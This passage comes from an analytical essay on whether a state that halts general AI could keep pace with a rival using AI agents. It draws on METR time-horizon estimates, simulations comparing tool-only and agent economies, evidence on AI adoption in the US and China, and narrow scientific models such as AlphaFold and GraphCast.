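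Barak accepts that agents are useful, and he does not claim that tools alone would bring the same economic benefits.

Prediction probably explains less of a model's ability now than it did then, because reinforcement learning has made models better at coding and mathematics. But those gains still build on a model that has learned from an enormous amount of text.

If Barak is even roughly right, turning a model into an agent takes little compute compared with training the model. If the terms of the halt permitted agents, a halting state could build them from its pre-halt models, perhaps within the 10²³ FLOP that the MIRI draft allows for further training. Its rival's advantage would then come mainly from a newer and more capable underlying model.

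### The human bottleneck

Suppose the two sides had equally good models, but the halting state insisted that a person approve each important step. Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, gives the cost in time. If AI makes a share p of the work s times faster and the rest takes as long as before, then

speed-up = 1/((1 − p) + p/s)

If tools make 80 per cent of a project ten times faster and people do the remaining 20 per cent at their old pace, the project takes 0.2 + 0.08 = 0.28 of the original time, which makes it about 3.6 times faster. Agents that do the same for 99 per cent of the work cut the time to 0.109 of the original, which makes the project about 9.2 times faster. These shares are only illustrative, but with them the gap widens as the AI gets faster.

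| Share of the work that AI speeds up | AI 10 times faster | AI 100 times faster | AI takes no time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% (tools) | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 99% (agents) | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |

If AI is ten times faster than people, a state using agents finishes about two and a half times as fast as one using tools. If AI is a hundred times faster, the state using agents finishes more than ten times as fast. Better tools barely help a state whose people already account for most of the delay. Gwern gives the example of a trading program in which human oversight takes up half the time, so better software can at most double its speed.

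A halting state could respond by adding people. If ten reviewers could divide the human part of the project perfectly, that part would take 2 per cent of the original time instead of 20, and the state would finish ten times faster than before, slightly ahead of the agents in the example. This might work for inspecting thousands of separate designs, but it would help little with a series of experiments in which each depends on the last, or with a decision that one commander has to make.

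The state could also follow Drexler and have people monitor the work instead of approving each step. That would remove most of the delay, but the system would then be close to a supervised agent. Whether it still counts as tool AI depends on how well people can control it. A halting state may have to choose between fast tools and careful human checks.

### People with AI and AI alone

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, tries to measure how much work agents can do on their own. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. Researchers estimate how long each task would take a human expert, then fit a curve that predicts a model's chance of success from that time. The model's time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts it will succeed half the time.

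Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues updated METR's evidence in November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that the leading models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can now complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task they can complete doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

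A model with a week-long horizon has about a 50 per cent chance of completing a week-long task, so the figure does not mean that an employer could leave it alone for a week. The horizon is much shorter at higher success rates. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026 was 14 and a half hours at a 50 per cent success rate, but only about an hour at 80 per cent.

The estimates for long tasks are also rough. METR had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and had estimated the rest (*Time Horizon 1.1*, 2026). In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (2026), the pseudonymous forum writer ErnestScribbler calculates that a systematic error in the human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, which would put a 40-hour estimate anywhere from 17 to 92 hours. The doubling time is more dependable, since it changed by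 less than 10 per cent in every version of the analysis.

The horizons may also understate what agents can do. In early 2026, the METR researcher Ajeya Cotra pointed in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* to agents that had written a web browser and a C compiler, imperfectly, from very clear specifications. Such projects would take a person weeks or months, far longer than the agents' measured horizons at the time. A state that halted in late 2026 would keep models able to do such work, and it would lose their speed only if its rules required people to approve each small step.

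Agents do worse when the work calls for judgment. Newsroom America reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none useful. Models also fell short of people at scoring philosophical arguments. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met Epoch's standard for an employee, not even the two that scored highest on its capabilities index.

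How much a person still adds ranges from very little to a great deal, depending on the work. In chess, people once improved the engines' play but later made it worse. Gwern suspects that something similar has happened in aviation, where human error causes most accidents, and doubts that a pilot still makes an automated aircraft safer overall. Accident statistics are weak evidence for this because they leave out the failures that pilots caught in time. But people who rely on a machine lose practice, as drivers do when they follow a navigation app, and their checks on the machine become less useful.

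At present, autonomy helps most with long tasks whose results a computer can check, such as software projects with clear specifications. A halting state's experts would still be useful for setting goals, choosing research directions and judging unclear results, but the rival can use its own experts for the same work while its agents do the rest. Unlike the halting state, the rival can also choose between agents and tools used by people, depending on which works better for each task.

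### Agents that improve AI

A rival's speed advantage would be harder to cope with if it kept growing than if it stayed fixed. It might grow if the rival used its agents to develop better AI, which then sped up the next round of development.

The most detailed evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff spent eleven weeks examining the company's internal data and interviewing about fifteen employees. The main result, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), is that scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index had risen since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

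Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that METR tentatively attributes about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to AI assistance. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Its estimate falls to 1.4 times when it includes other companies' models, and much of the evidence concerns tasks with clear answers. Outsiders can't fully check METR's reasoning because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. AI seems fairly likely to be speeding up AI development, but the size of the effect is much less certain.

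Doubling the pace of progress requires far more than doubling the pace of the researchers, for reasons Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. She did not take part in METR's assessment.

A model's overall capability depends on the computation used to train it multiplied by the efficiency of the training methods, so the growth rates of the two add. If efficiency grows at rate a and computation at rate c, total growth is a + c. To double total growth while c stays the same, efficiency must grow at 2a + c, which is 2 + c/a times its old rate. If a and c were equal, efficiency would have to grow three times as fast as before. Cotra uses a range of two to three times.

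Better methods in turn require both researchers and computation for experiments. Cotra assumes that the two matter equally, so that

research speed = √(labour × experiment computation)

With the same computation, making research two to three times faster takes the equivalent of four to nine times as much labour. Cotra raises this estimate to about ten times, because faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner. Anthropic's staff informally report about a twelvefold uplift.

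Cotra compares this to each researcher living through ten days while everyone else lives through one. She doubts that Anthropic could have achieved the same by hiring more people, no matter how many. If she is right, a state that halts general AI could not make up for a rival's research agents just by employing more scientists.

Yet a tenfold gain for the researchers only doubles the company's progress. Once agents relieve the shortage of human labour, the supply of chips for experiments limits progress. The gain the researchers need also depends on where past progress came from. If better methods have mattered much more than growth in training computation, c/a is small, and the labour needed would be nearer the bottom of Cotra's range.

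Agents are much less impressive when they have to invent something on their own. For example, models designed useless tests for METR, and designing tests is part of AI research.

Such failures are compatible with Anthropic's faster progress. Even agents that produce few good ideas could greatly speed up a laboratory by writing code and running experiments for researchers who supply the main ideas. The acceleration at Anthropic comes from people and AI working together, so it doesn't show that AI has to be autonomous to improve AI. A state that halted general AI would miss this acceleration mainly because it had stopped the research, whether it used its models as agents or as tools.

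### What a three-year gap would mean

Epoch AI reported in September 2026 that the best score on its capabilities index had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. In November, Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174. If a state halted at that level and its rival kept improving at the earlier rate, the rival would reach about 216 after three years, a lead of about 42 points.

Points on the index have no fixed meaning, so it helps to look back over the same length of time. In November 2023 the leading models belonged to the GPT-4 family, and METR puts the time horizon of that month's version at about four minutes. The leading models of late 2026 have time horizons of about 40 hours, some 600 times as long. The 2023 version of GPT-4 could answer most arithmetic questions about a company's accounts. By early 2026, agents built on newer models could write a C compiler, though not perfectly.

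The figure of 600 overstates the change in one respect, because equal multiples of task length aren't equal steps in difficulty. Fithian reanalysed 26 models on 228 tasks in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) and found that moving from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was much easier than moving from 30 minutes to five hours. Still, anyone who had to compete in software today with only the AI of November 2023 would be at a severe disadvantage. A halting state could be in a similar position three years after it stopped, at least in work that depends on general ability.

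The gap could also grow faster than the trend. At twice the pace, the rival would gain 84 points in three years. If each improvement sped up the next, even that figure would be too low. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement, in which AI takes over the work of improving itself, less than a year away. He adds that the estimates could be wrong or progress could meet a bottleneck. One possible bottleneck is the models' weak judgment in METR's evaluations.

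All these projections assume a rival with as many chips as today's leading companies. A rival short of chips would advance more slowly. By Cotra's formula, if it had the same researchers but a hundredth of the computation for experiments, it would do research at a tenth of the speed. It would also have fewer agents to do the research, since they run on chips, and its training runs would be smaller. At a tenth of the trend's rate, it would take thirty years to build the lead that a well-supplied rival would have in three.

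## How much economic power would a state give up by using only tools?

A state with a bigger economy can buy more chips, pay more scientists and support a larger army. If general agents made a rival's economy grow much faster, a state that had halted general AI could fall behind in all three within a few decades, even while its own people grew richer.

*Quantifying AI's Economic Potential* (Sytsma, 2025), a report for the American research organisation RAND, estimates that an economy with autonomous agents would on average be about 3.6 times as large by 2045 as the same economy restricted to tools. A minority of extreme simulations accounts for much of that average, and the typical difference is closer to 65 per cent.

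### Tool World and Agent World

Sytsma simulates one advanced economy, modelled mainly on the United States, under two sets of rules. In Tool World, AI helps human researchers but cannot do any job by itself. In Agent World, AI agents work at least as well as people, and firms can create more of them by buying computing hardware. Both versions start in 2025 with the same population, capital and technology.

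Output in Tool World follows a standard formula from growth economics:

Y = K^α × (A × L)^(1 − α)

Here Y is output, K is physical capital such as factories and machines, L is the number of human workers, and A is the level of technology. The exponent α is capital's share of output, which Sytsma sets at 0.35. AI does not appear in the formula, so it can raise output only by helping researchers improve A.

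In Agent World, the agents join the workforce:

Y = K^α × (A × (L + ωN))^(1 − α)

N is the number of agents, and ω is the number of human workers each one is equivalent to, from one to ten. The upper end allows for an agent that works around the clock and is about twice as productive per hour as a person. If the agents did as much work as all the human workers, the labour supply would double and output would rise by about 57 per cent (2^0.65 ≈ 1.57), even with no new factories.

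The supply of computing hardware limits the number of agents. Each unit of hardware supports between 0.00001 and 0.01 agents, a thousandfold range, because this number is very uncertain. The economy spends between 0.3 and 10 per cent of its output on hardware each year. Because the price falls by 15 per cent a year, the same money buys about 26 times as much hardware in 2045 as in 2025. From a starting year between 2026 and 2030, each unit also supports more agents as hardware gets cheaper. Sytsma uses this increase as a simplified way to represent agents helping to build and improve other agents.

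Technology improves through research:

yearly increase in A = λ × R^β × A^φ

R is research effort. Sytsma chooses λ so that productivity initially grows by 0.9 per cent a year. With β at 1 and φ at 0.45, technology grows at a rate of λR/A^0.55. Each time the level of technology, A, doubles, research effort must therefore rise by about 46 per cent to keep technology growing at the same rate. Economists describe this as ideas getting harder to find.

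In Tool World, AI makes each human researcher between 10 and 90 per cent more productive, so even the best tools do not quite double research effort. In Agent World, agents become researchers themselves, and each does the work of between one and 20 people. The number of human researchers grows slowly in both worlds, so Tool World depends on the size of its human population in a way that Agent World does not. Agent World usually grows faster, which Sytsma says is unsurprising.

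### A thousand simulations

Since many of these numbers are guesses, Sytsma ran 1,000 simulations covering 2025 to 2045, each with a different random combination.

| | No AI | Tool World | Agent World |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean growth per year | 1.8% | 2.0% | 5.8% |
| Median growth per year | 1.8% | 2.0% | 4.6% |
| Mean output in 2045, compared with no AI | 1.00 | 1.03 | 3.68 |
| Mean output in 2045, compared with Tool World | – | 1.00 | 3.55 |

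Agent World grew faster in 98 per cent of the runs. In the other 2 per cent, agents were inefficient or hardware was scarce, and Tool World grew faster by about a tenth of a percentage point a year.

The median growth rates imply a much smaller gap than the average ratio of 3.55. Over 20 years, annual growth of 4.6 per cent instead of 2.0 per cent makes an economy (1.046/1.020)^20 ≈ 1.65 times as large. The mean growth rates give a ratio of only about 2.1. The average ratio is higher because growth compounds, so a few very fast runs raise it greatly. In some of those runs, Agent World's output ended up several orders of magnitude larger than Tool World's.

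In most runs, Agent World began to pull ahead only after 10 to 15 years. If that is right, a state would lose rather little economic power in a ten-year halt, and most of its losses under the 20-year moratorium in *A Narrow Path* would come in the second decade. MIRI thinks its agreement might have to last longer than 20 years, and Sytsma warns that Agent World's lead could keep growing after 2045.

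The economic power a state would give up depends largely on how completely agents take over research. In economies where agents made up less than a quarter of researchers, growth improved only slightly. Where they made up at least 90 per cent, the advantage by 2045 was very large, though Sytsma's report variously gives it as more than 15, 25 or 30 percentage points a year. A cautious rival that left most research to humans might therefore gain little over a state that halted general AI.

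Sytsma also checked which inputs best predicted the gap. The strongest predictor was the number of agents a unit of hardware could support, and the share of output spent on hardware was also among the strongest. This favours MIRI's plan to deny chips to outsiders, because a rival with little hardware would face conditions like those in the runs where agents made the least difference.

For a society considered on its own, the economic loss from staying with tools looks modest. Sytsma calculates that, with future output discounted at 8 per cent a year, the safety of Tool World would have to be worth between 1.2 and 2.8 times the economy's 2025 output to make up for the output lost by 2045. The figure depends on how strongly the society dislikes risk. The economic loss would be worth accepting if it prevented a catastrophe. But the calculation compares a society with its own alternative future,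 so it leaves out the danger of living beside a rival that chose agents.

### What the model leaves out

A halting state would probably do better than Tool World. Tools add only 3 per cent to Tool World's output by 2045, because Sytsma assumes that they replace no labour. Real narrow systems already replace labour. A self-driving lorry needs no driver, and Google DeepMind's robot sorts brackets that a factory worker would otherwise sort. A halting state would keep such systems and the pre-halt models that can do long software tasks.

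Under the formula for Agent World, if permitted AI did as much work as a fifth of the human workforce, output would rise by about 13 per cent and the typical gap with the rival would shrink from 65 per cent to about 47 per cent. If it did as much work as half the workforce, output would rise by about 30 per cent and the gap would shrink to about 27 per cent. These are rough estimates that ignore any effect on investment or research, but they show how much of Sytsma's gap comes from assuming that tools cannot automate work.

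Sytsma makes generous assumptions about Agent World to find an upper limit. In this scenario, an employer can replace any worker with an agent and lose nothing, nobody has to spend time coordinating the agents, and no customer insists on dealing with a person. Sytsma acknowledges that studies of current AI usually find that it works best alongside people. If that remained true, human labour would still limit growth, and Agent World would grow much more slowly.

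Sytsma also assumes that developers have solved alignment, so the agents reliably do what people want, and that the economy adjusts to them without disruption. Workers who lose their jobs move easily to new ones or enjoy more leisure, and voters do not turn against the technology. The model has no explicit limit on electricity, though Sytsma cites an estimate that AI data centres could need 327 gigawatts by 2030, nearly four times the total for 2022. A real rival would have to deal with these problems, so it would gain less than in the model.

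A few of the model's limits understate the gap. The model counts an agent as at most ten workers in production, yet Sytsma accepts that AI might become thousands of times more efficient than a person at some tasks. But most of the corrections favour the halting state, so the typical gap after 20 years could well be less than 65 per cent.

The model also covers only one economy at a time, with no trade, copying or war, so applying it to two rivals requires knowing their starting sizes. If they started equal, the rival using general AI would typically be 65 per cent larger after 20 years. A halting coalition that started with three times the rival's output would still have about 1.8 times as much in the typical case, but the rival would overtake it if general AI gave a 3.55-fold advantage from an equal start. MIRI's coalition, which includes both the United States and China, would start with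 far more than three times the output of any outsider. If the United States or China halted alone, it would have no such lead over the other.

### Outgrowing the rest of the world

Tom Davidson takes the fast runs more seriously. In *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), which he describes as speculative, he asks whether the leader in AI could come to dominate the world economy without attacking anyone. The piece was published by Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI.

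Under ordinary exponential growth, two economies that grow at the same rate keep the same relative size. The American economy is about eight times as large as the British one and would stay that way. Davidson expects this to change once AI can do both mental and physical work. A country could then use its output to create more labour, which would produce more output, and its growth rate would itself keep rising. He illustrates this with the equation

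Y(t) = Y₀/(1 − kY₀t)

where Y₀ is the economy's starting size, t is time and k is a constant. The growth rate at any moment is k × Y, so a larger economy grows faster. Suppose one economy is twice the size of another and starts out growing at 4 per cent a year, while the smaller one grows at 2 per cent. After 20 years, the larger has grown fivefold and the smaller by two-thirds, and the ratio between them has gone from two to six. After 25 years, the equation gives the larger economy infinite output, so it can describe only a limited period.

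Trade makes it harder for one country to outgrow the rest. If the others all trade with each other, they grow as a single bloc, and the leader must start with more than half of world output to outgrow them. The United States has about a quarter. Davidson thinks AI could raise the US share to about 70 per cent if it grew as Britain's did during the industrial revolution, and the United States and its allies together already have more than half. No country makes everything it needs, but he argues that a leader of that size could withdraw from trade gradually, or threaten to do so to get favourable terms.

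Davidson finds copying a more serious obstacle to one country outgrowing the rest of the world. Imitating a technology is much easier than inventing it, which helped Japan and China catch up in the twentieth century. American companies would also compete to sell their AI's advice abroad. If workers in a German factory followed an American system's instructions for building a new kind of robot, the robots and the factory would be in Germany. Davidson tentatively concludes that the leading country could outgrow the rest of the world, but only through a large, coordinated effort to stop its technology from spreading. He does not know whether any country would make that effort.

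A commenter on the LessWrong forum's version of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* disputes that secrets would spread so easily. The commenter argues that once AI does all the research, no human employee would know the important discoveries and no human spy could join the team. They believe that even a small country with a head start of years, and maybe of months, could outgrow the others if nobody attacked it or imposed a very strong embargo. The embargo condition matters here because MIRI proposes an embargo on chips.

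Davidson's requirement of half the world's output applies when every bloc has the AI that makes growth accelerate. A halting coalition would lack that AI, however large it was. If the rival's growth kept accelerating and the coalition's did not, the rival would eventually overtake it, even from a much smaller start. The coalition could copy some of the rival's inventions, since a new vaccine or alloy works just as well in a country without general agents, but copying the agents themselves would end the halt.

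*Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026) models two competing blocs that both use general AI, one with a head start of 3 to 24 months. The gap may then close as the follower copies the leader, or widen as the leader improves its AI and reinvests its profits in hardware. Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations of 20 years each. The blocs tended back towards equality in about a fifth of them, and the leader's income reached at least 100 times the follower's in about half. Such a leader could spend at least ten times the follower's entire income on hardware by using a tenth of its own.

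About half of the simulations ended in a hundredfold gap, but this does not mean the chance of such a gap is 50 per cent. The result depends heavily on a number that describes what happens to a lead in AI if nothing else changes. The lead shrinks through copying when the number is negative, and grows when it is positive because better AI speeds up its own improvement. Sytsma drew the number evenly from −0.30 to 0.50, so it was positive in five-eighths of cases, or about 2,500 runs. Of those, 1,942 ended in a hundredfold gap, compared with only 82 of the remaining 1,500 or so, about one in 18.

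A rival's chance of becoming economically dominant depends mostly on whether AI can keep accelerating its own development. METR's evidence from Anthropic suggests that some acceleration has begun, but not that it will continue for decades. A state that halted general AI would be in a weaker position than the follower Sytsma describes, because that follower keeps developing general AI.

Sytsma also tested what the follower could do once the leader was five times as rich. One package combined tight controls on advanced chips with limits on the leader's ability to build more infrastructure. At medium strength, the package prevented a hundredfold gap in about two-thirds of cases without self-improving AI, but in only 6 per cent of cases with it. Stronger measures taken earlier prevented about a quarter of the gaps in the self-improving cases. A coalition relying on chip controls would do much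 better to impose them at the start of a halt than once it was visibly falling behind.

### The case for adoption

*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "dominance doctrine" for the belief that the first developer of sufficiently advanced AI will overpower everyone else. It contrasts this with the replacement doctrine, which holds that AI will take over much human work without fundamentally changing how economies and states compete. People who hold the replacement doctrine tend to care less about who has the best model and more about who puts AI to use.

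The political scientist Jeffrey Ding gives this view a historical basis in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024). He studies general-purpose technologies, such as electricity and computers, which have uses throughout the economy and keep improving for decades. He argues that a country becomes dominant by spreading these technologies widely, and that this depends on training large numbers of ordinary engineers to adapt them. A common alternative theory is that dominance comes from controlling the most exciting new industry.

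In the late nineteenth century, Germany led the world in chemicals, but the United States became the leading economic power. Ding attributes this to the spread of machine tools and interchangeable parts through many American industries, helped by a broad supply of mechanical engineers. Japan later took the lead in important parts of the electronics industry but did not overtake the United States economically, though many people had expected it to. Ding attributes this to the wider use of computers across the American economy.

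A halting state could follow much of this advice, since no proposed halt would stop it from training engineers. However, the countries in Ding's cases could all keep improving the technology or buy better versions. American factories in 1900, for example, did not have to use the machine tools of 1870. A halting state's general models would stay roughly as they were when the halt began, so Ding's history is better evidence that adoption matters than that it can replace progress.

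The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI will take decades to transform the economy, however quickly the models improve. A new method has to become a useful product, and organisations then have to change how they work. Laws and habits slow this down, especially where mistakes could kill people. Factories were similarly slow to benefit from electric motors. Owners gained little from replacing the steam engine with one large motor, and it took about 40 years for many of them to rebuild their factories around small motors at each machine.

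If AI spreads at roughly that speed, a rival's newest agents would take years to affect most of its economy, and a halting state would have time to get more from the models it kept. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote before the agents of 2026, which can complete some tasks that take a person a week. Software is a good place to look for an exception to slow adoption, because those agents are strongest there and firms can adopt them most easily.

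### More code, but few more releases

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They used records of each developer's AI use to compare developers who adopted a tool with similar ones who had not. Tools that complete a line of code as the developer types increased coding activity by 40 per cent. The total gain reached 140 per cent with interactive coding agents and 180 per cent with autonomous agents.

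The gains shrank between writing code and releasing a product. MIT Sloan reports that the 180 per cent increase in coding activity brought only 50 per cent more projects and 30 per cent more releases. The researchers also found a moderate rise in the number of new apps in four large app marketplaces, but no increase in the total time people spent using apps.

Demirer and colleagues attribute this to weak links, a form of the human bottleneck, since someone still has to decide what to build, check it and release it. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort. The elasticity measures how easily one can replace the other, and a value below one means each is much less useful without the other.

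A simple formula shows how restrictive a value of 0.25 is. If AI and people contribute equally at first, and the human effort h stays at 1 while the AI effort a grows, then

output = (½a^(−3) + ½h^(−3))^(−1/3)

The exponent is 1 − 1/0.25 = −3. The last column of the table shows what would happen if AI could replace people perfectly, as Sytsma assumes for Agent World.

| AI effort multiplied by | Output with an elasticity of 0.25 | Output with perfect substitution |
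|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.21 | 1.5 |
| 10 | 1.26 | 5.5 |
| 100 | 1.26 | 50.5 |

With weak links, output never rises by more than 26 per cent, however much AI effort the firm adds. That figure assumes equal starting shares, but there would be a ceiling with any shares. If most industries are like this, a rival could have far better agents and still produce only a little more than a halting state, until it automated the human steps too.

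The study is also encouraging for a halting state because most of the increase in coding activity came before full autonomy. Moving from interactive to autonomous agents raised activity by about 17 per cent, from 2.4 to 2.8 times the original level. A state that kept its interactive tools would therefore give up much less than the full 180 per cent increase.

However, those steps are weak links because people still do them. A rival that went on developing general agents could train them to test and release software, which would raise the elasticity. A halting state would find it harder to remove the same bottleneck because it could not substantially improve its models. Demirer and colleagues measured the effect of early 2026 tools in firms that had barely begun to reorganise, so their estimate may soon be out of date for both states.

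### China's AI Plus policy

The United States and China both develop frontier models, but China has made AI adoption an explicit national goal. In *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, Kahl and Mitre argue that the US government focuses too much on the race for AGI. They identify four others: to use AI in the armed forces and intelligence services, to use it throughout the economy, to supply the rest of the world with AI infrastructure, and to avoid a "race to the bottom" on safety.

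They think the United States has a narrow lead in AGI and a less secure position elsewhere. China installs more industrial robots than any other country and runs some factories around the clock without workers. It also offers poorer countries subsidised AI systems that are good enough for their needs. A state that halted general AI could still compete in all these areas with permitted AI. It would have good reason to, because customers who already depended on its systems might be slower to switch to the rival's.

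Kahl and Mitre still want the United States to protect its lead in frontier AI. One reason they doubt that being first will prove decisive is that the best Chinese models are only months behind. Adoption matters a great deal when two countries' models are nearly equal, but it would matter less if one country's models were ten years older than the other's.

The State Council, China's central government, launched its AI Plus policy in 2025 to speed up the use of AI in almost every industry by 2035. The policy aims for more than 70 per cent adoption of new smart devices and AI agents by 2027 and more than 90 per cent by 2030. It also supports research and computing power, so China is not choosing adoption over better models.

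AI use has grown quickly since then, though the official figures are hard to reconcile. Xinhua's *China's AI evolving fast from pilot to application* (2026) reports the planning agency's figure of more than 80 per cent penetration in key industries. A day later, Xinhua's *China's core AI industry tops 1.2 trillion yuan* (2026) quoted an industry ministry official who put use among major manufacturers at just over 30 per cent. China Innovation Watch (2026) cites a third estimate, that industrial use rose from 9.6 to 47.5 per cent in one year. These figures presumably measure different things, and a firm that uses a chatbot to answer customers may count the same as one that has automated its production line.

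There is much less evidence of economic gains. *As Chinese Firms Crank Up AI Adoption ROI Remains Elusive* (Zhang, 2026) describes a survey of 160 Chinese companies by the consulting firm Accenture. Among those that had run AI trials, 88 per cent had moved beyond them, up from 46 per cent a year earlier. But only 14 per cent of companies, up from 9 per cent the year before, had raised production efficiency by more than 10 per cent, or revenue or profit by more than 5 per cent.

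Cost is part of the problem. Accenture found that the amount of AI processing used for the same task could vary 17-fold, depending on how a firm broke the task down and which model it chose. In addition, only 18 per cent of the companies that had given staff AI assistants had systematically changed their processes. Accenture's head of AI in China compared this to putting electric motors in old steam factories, as Narayanan and Kapoor do.

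Some companies did benefit. According to Zhang, Taikang Life Insurance combined the rules for more than 1,000 products with the reasoning from 50,000 past cases, and its system now judges applications with over 95 per cent accuracy. An agent who uploads a medical report gets full advice within a minute. The system required well-organised data and knowledge of the business, and a state that halted general AI could keep improving both. A year of AI Plus is too short to show whether such cases will become common. It does show that a government can raise firms' use of AI much faster than their productivity.

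### When both sides adopt

A state can make up for weaker AI by using it more widely. If its tools make a workplace 10 per cent more productive and 80 per cent of workplaces use them, its economy gains 8 per cent. A rival that has reached only 20 per cent of workplaces needs a 40 per cent gain in each to match that. Once the rival also reaches 80 per cent, it gains more with any AI that raises a workplace's productivity by more than 10 per cent. Adoption cannot go above 100 per cent, while the rival's AI can keep getting better, so the halting state's advantage would be temporary.

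A rival that concentrates on the frontier can also adopt AI quickly. China Innovation Watch estimates that 54.6 per cent of people in the United States and 42.8 per cent in China were using generative AI at the end of 2025, even though China had the national adoption policy. Yicai's *China's AI Users Top 700 Million as Adoption Rate Exceeds 50%* reports that China then passed 50 per cent in the first half of 2026. User counts are a poor measure of productivity, and The Wire China notes that they miss many people who use adapted versions of free Chinese models. Still, these figures give a halting state no reason to expect its rival to neglect adoption.

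Better AI may also be easier to adopt. Much of the delay in adopting AI comes from connecting a model to old software, cleaning up records and teaching staff to use it, and a capable agent could do some of that work. Sytsma's model of two blocs includes this effect but varies its strength from zero to one, because nobody has measured it for AGI. If the effect is strong, the rival's adoption would speed up just as the halting state was running out of workplaces to convert to tool AI.

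Adopting tool AI would help a halting state most in the first decade or so, before the gap in Sytsma's simulations usually opens, and against a rival that lacked the chips to run agents throughout its economy. It would also leave the state better prepared if the halt ended. Taikang's organised case records would be at least as useful with a better model, and a factory that had already changed its working methods could upgrade quickly.

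How much the remaining gap matters depends on what the state wants. Erica Lonergan and Benjamin Jensen, in CSIS's *AI and Grand Strategy*, argue for American restraint abroad. They say a gap with a rival matters only if it is large enough to endanger the United States itself, and they count on nuclear weapons to keep the country safe. Their standard is close to sufficiency, though they want heavy investment in American AI and do not argue for a halt.

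By that standard, a halting state might tolerate a rival whose economy was 65 per cent larger. On most estimates, the Soviet economy was never much more than half the size of the American one, but the Soviet Union remained a military rival for four decades, though its people suffered greatly for it. A halting state could not do the same if its rival's economy were a hundred times larger, because the rival could match the state's entire yearly output with 1 per cent of its own.

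## Can narrow scientific tools keep pace with general research agents?

In Sytsma's simulations, the rival's economy pulled far ahead mainly in the runs where agents took over research. A state that halted general AI could avoid much of that gap if its human scientists, working with good tools, made discoveries nearly as fast as agents did. Aguirre believes scientists with such tools could eventually achieve almost all the benefits that agents would. He argues in *Keep the Future Human* that the world already has nuclear physicists and millions of other talented people, so AI only needs to give them better tools. He accepts that cures for diseases would take longer and calls this "a real cost".

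He thinks the delay is worth it because people could still build AGI later, once they knew how to do so safely, and nearly everyone would then share the rewards. That argument is about humanity as a whole, but a halting state would also have to worry about how its rival used its discoveries in the meantime. A scenario from the Foresight Institute, to which Aguirre contributed, describes how tools might deliver many of the benefits people expect from AGI. It is meant to start discussion, so it can't settle how long the delay would be.

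### What narrow models have achieved

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, and the shape largely determines what the protein does. Working out one shape in a laboratory can take months or years. AlphaFold predicts it from the order of the amino acids. The program first looks up related proteins in other species. Two positions in the chain that tend to change together during evolution probably touch in the folded protein. A neural network trained on known structures then uses these clues to predict the three-dimensional shape.

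*Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) reports the results of a 2020 blind test on proteins whose structures laboratories had determined but not yet published. AlphaFold's median error in the protein's backbone was 0.96 ångströms, less than the width of a carbon atom, compared with 2.8 for the next best method. AlphaFold is less reliable for proteins that change shape, which fits Aguirre's warning that narrow systems can fail on unusual cases. But general models have not replaced it. Anthropic's *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* (2026) describes general models that designed new proteins but still used specialised programs to predict their shapes.

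Evo 2, the DNA model, learned to predict the next letter of a genetic sequence. It can therefore flag a mutation as probably harmful if the altered sequence looks very unlike anything in nature. It can also write new sequences. King and colleagues, in *Generative design of novel bacteriophages with genome language models* (2025), used Evo models to write complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria. They built nearly 300 of these genomes, and 16 produced working viruses. Forkast notes that anyone can download Evo 2, so it would remain available during a halt.

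Weather forecasting is an especially clear test of narrow models because the right answer arrives within days. Google DeepMind's GraphCast takes the weather now and six hours ago, predicts the weather six hours ahead, then repeats the step with its own prediction. In *Learning skillful medium-range global weather forecasting* (2023), Lam, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues found it more accurate than the leading conventional forecast, from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, on 90 per cent of 1,380 measures. GraphCast needed less than a minute on one chip to produce a ten-day forecast. Training took 32 chips about four weeks, or at most about 2 × 10²² FLOP, which is a fiftieth of the level at which the MIRI draft bans training.

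Materials models have a weaker record in the laboratory. GNoME, also from Google DeepMind, predicts whether a proposed crystal would be stable or break down into other substances. Merchant, Batzner and colleagues reported 381,000 new stable crystals in *Scaling deep learning for materials discovery* (2023), and other laboratories had independently made 736 of the predicted structures. That year, researchers reported that an automated laboratory in Berkeley had made 41 new materials in 17 days, out of 58 attempted. Leeman, Liu and colleagues re-examined its measurements in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* (2024) and concluded that it had discovered no new materials.

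Aguirre's claim therefore has good support where scientists have a well-defined question and plenty of data. Someone still has to choose the question, and these models can't help much with that.

### From specialised provers to general models

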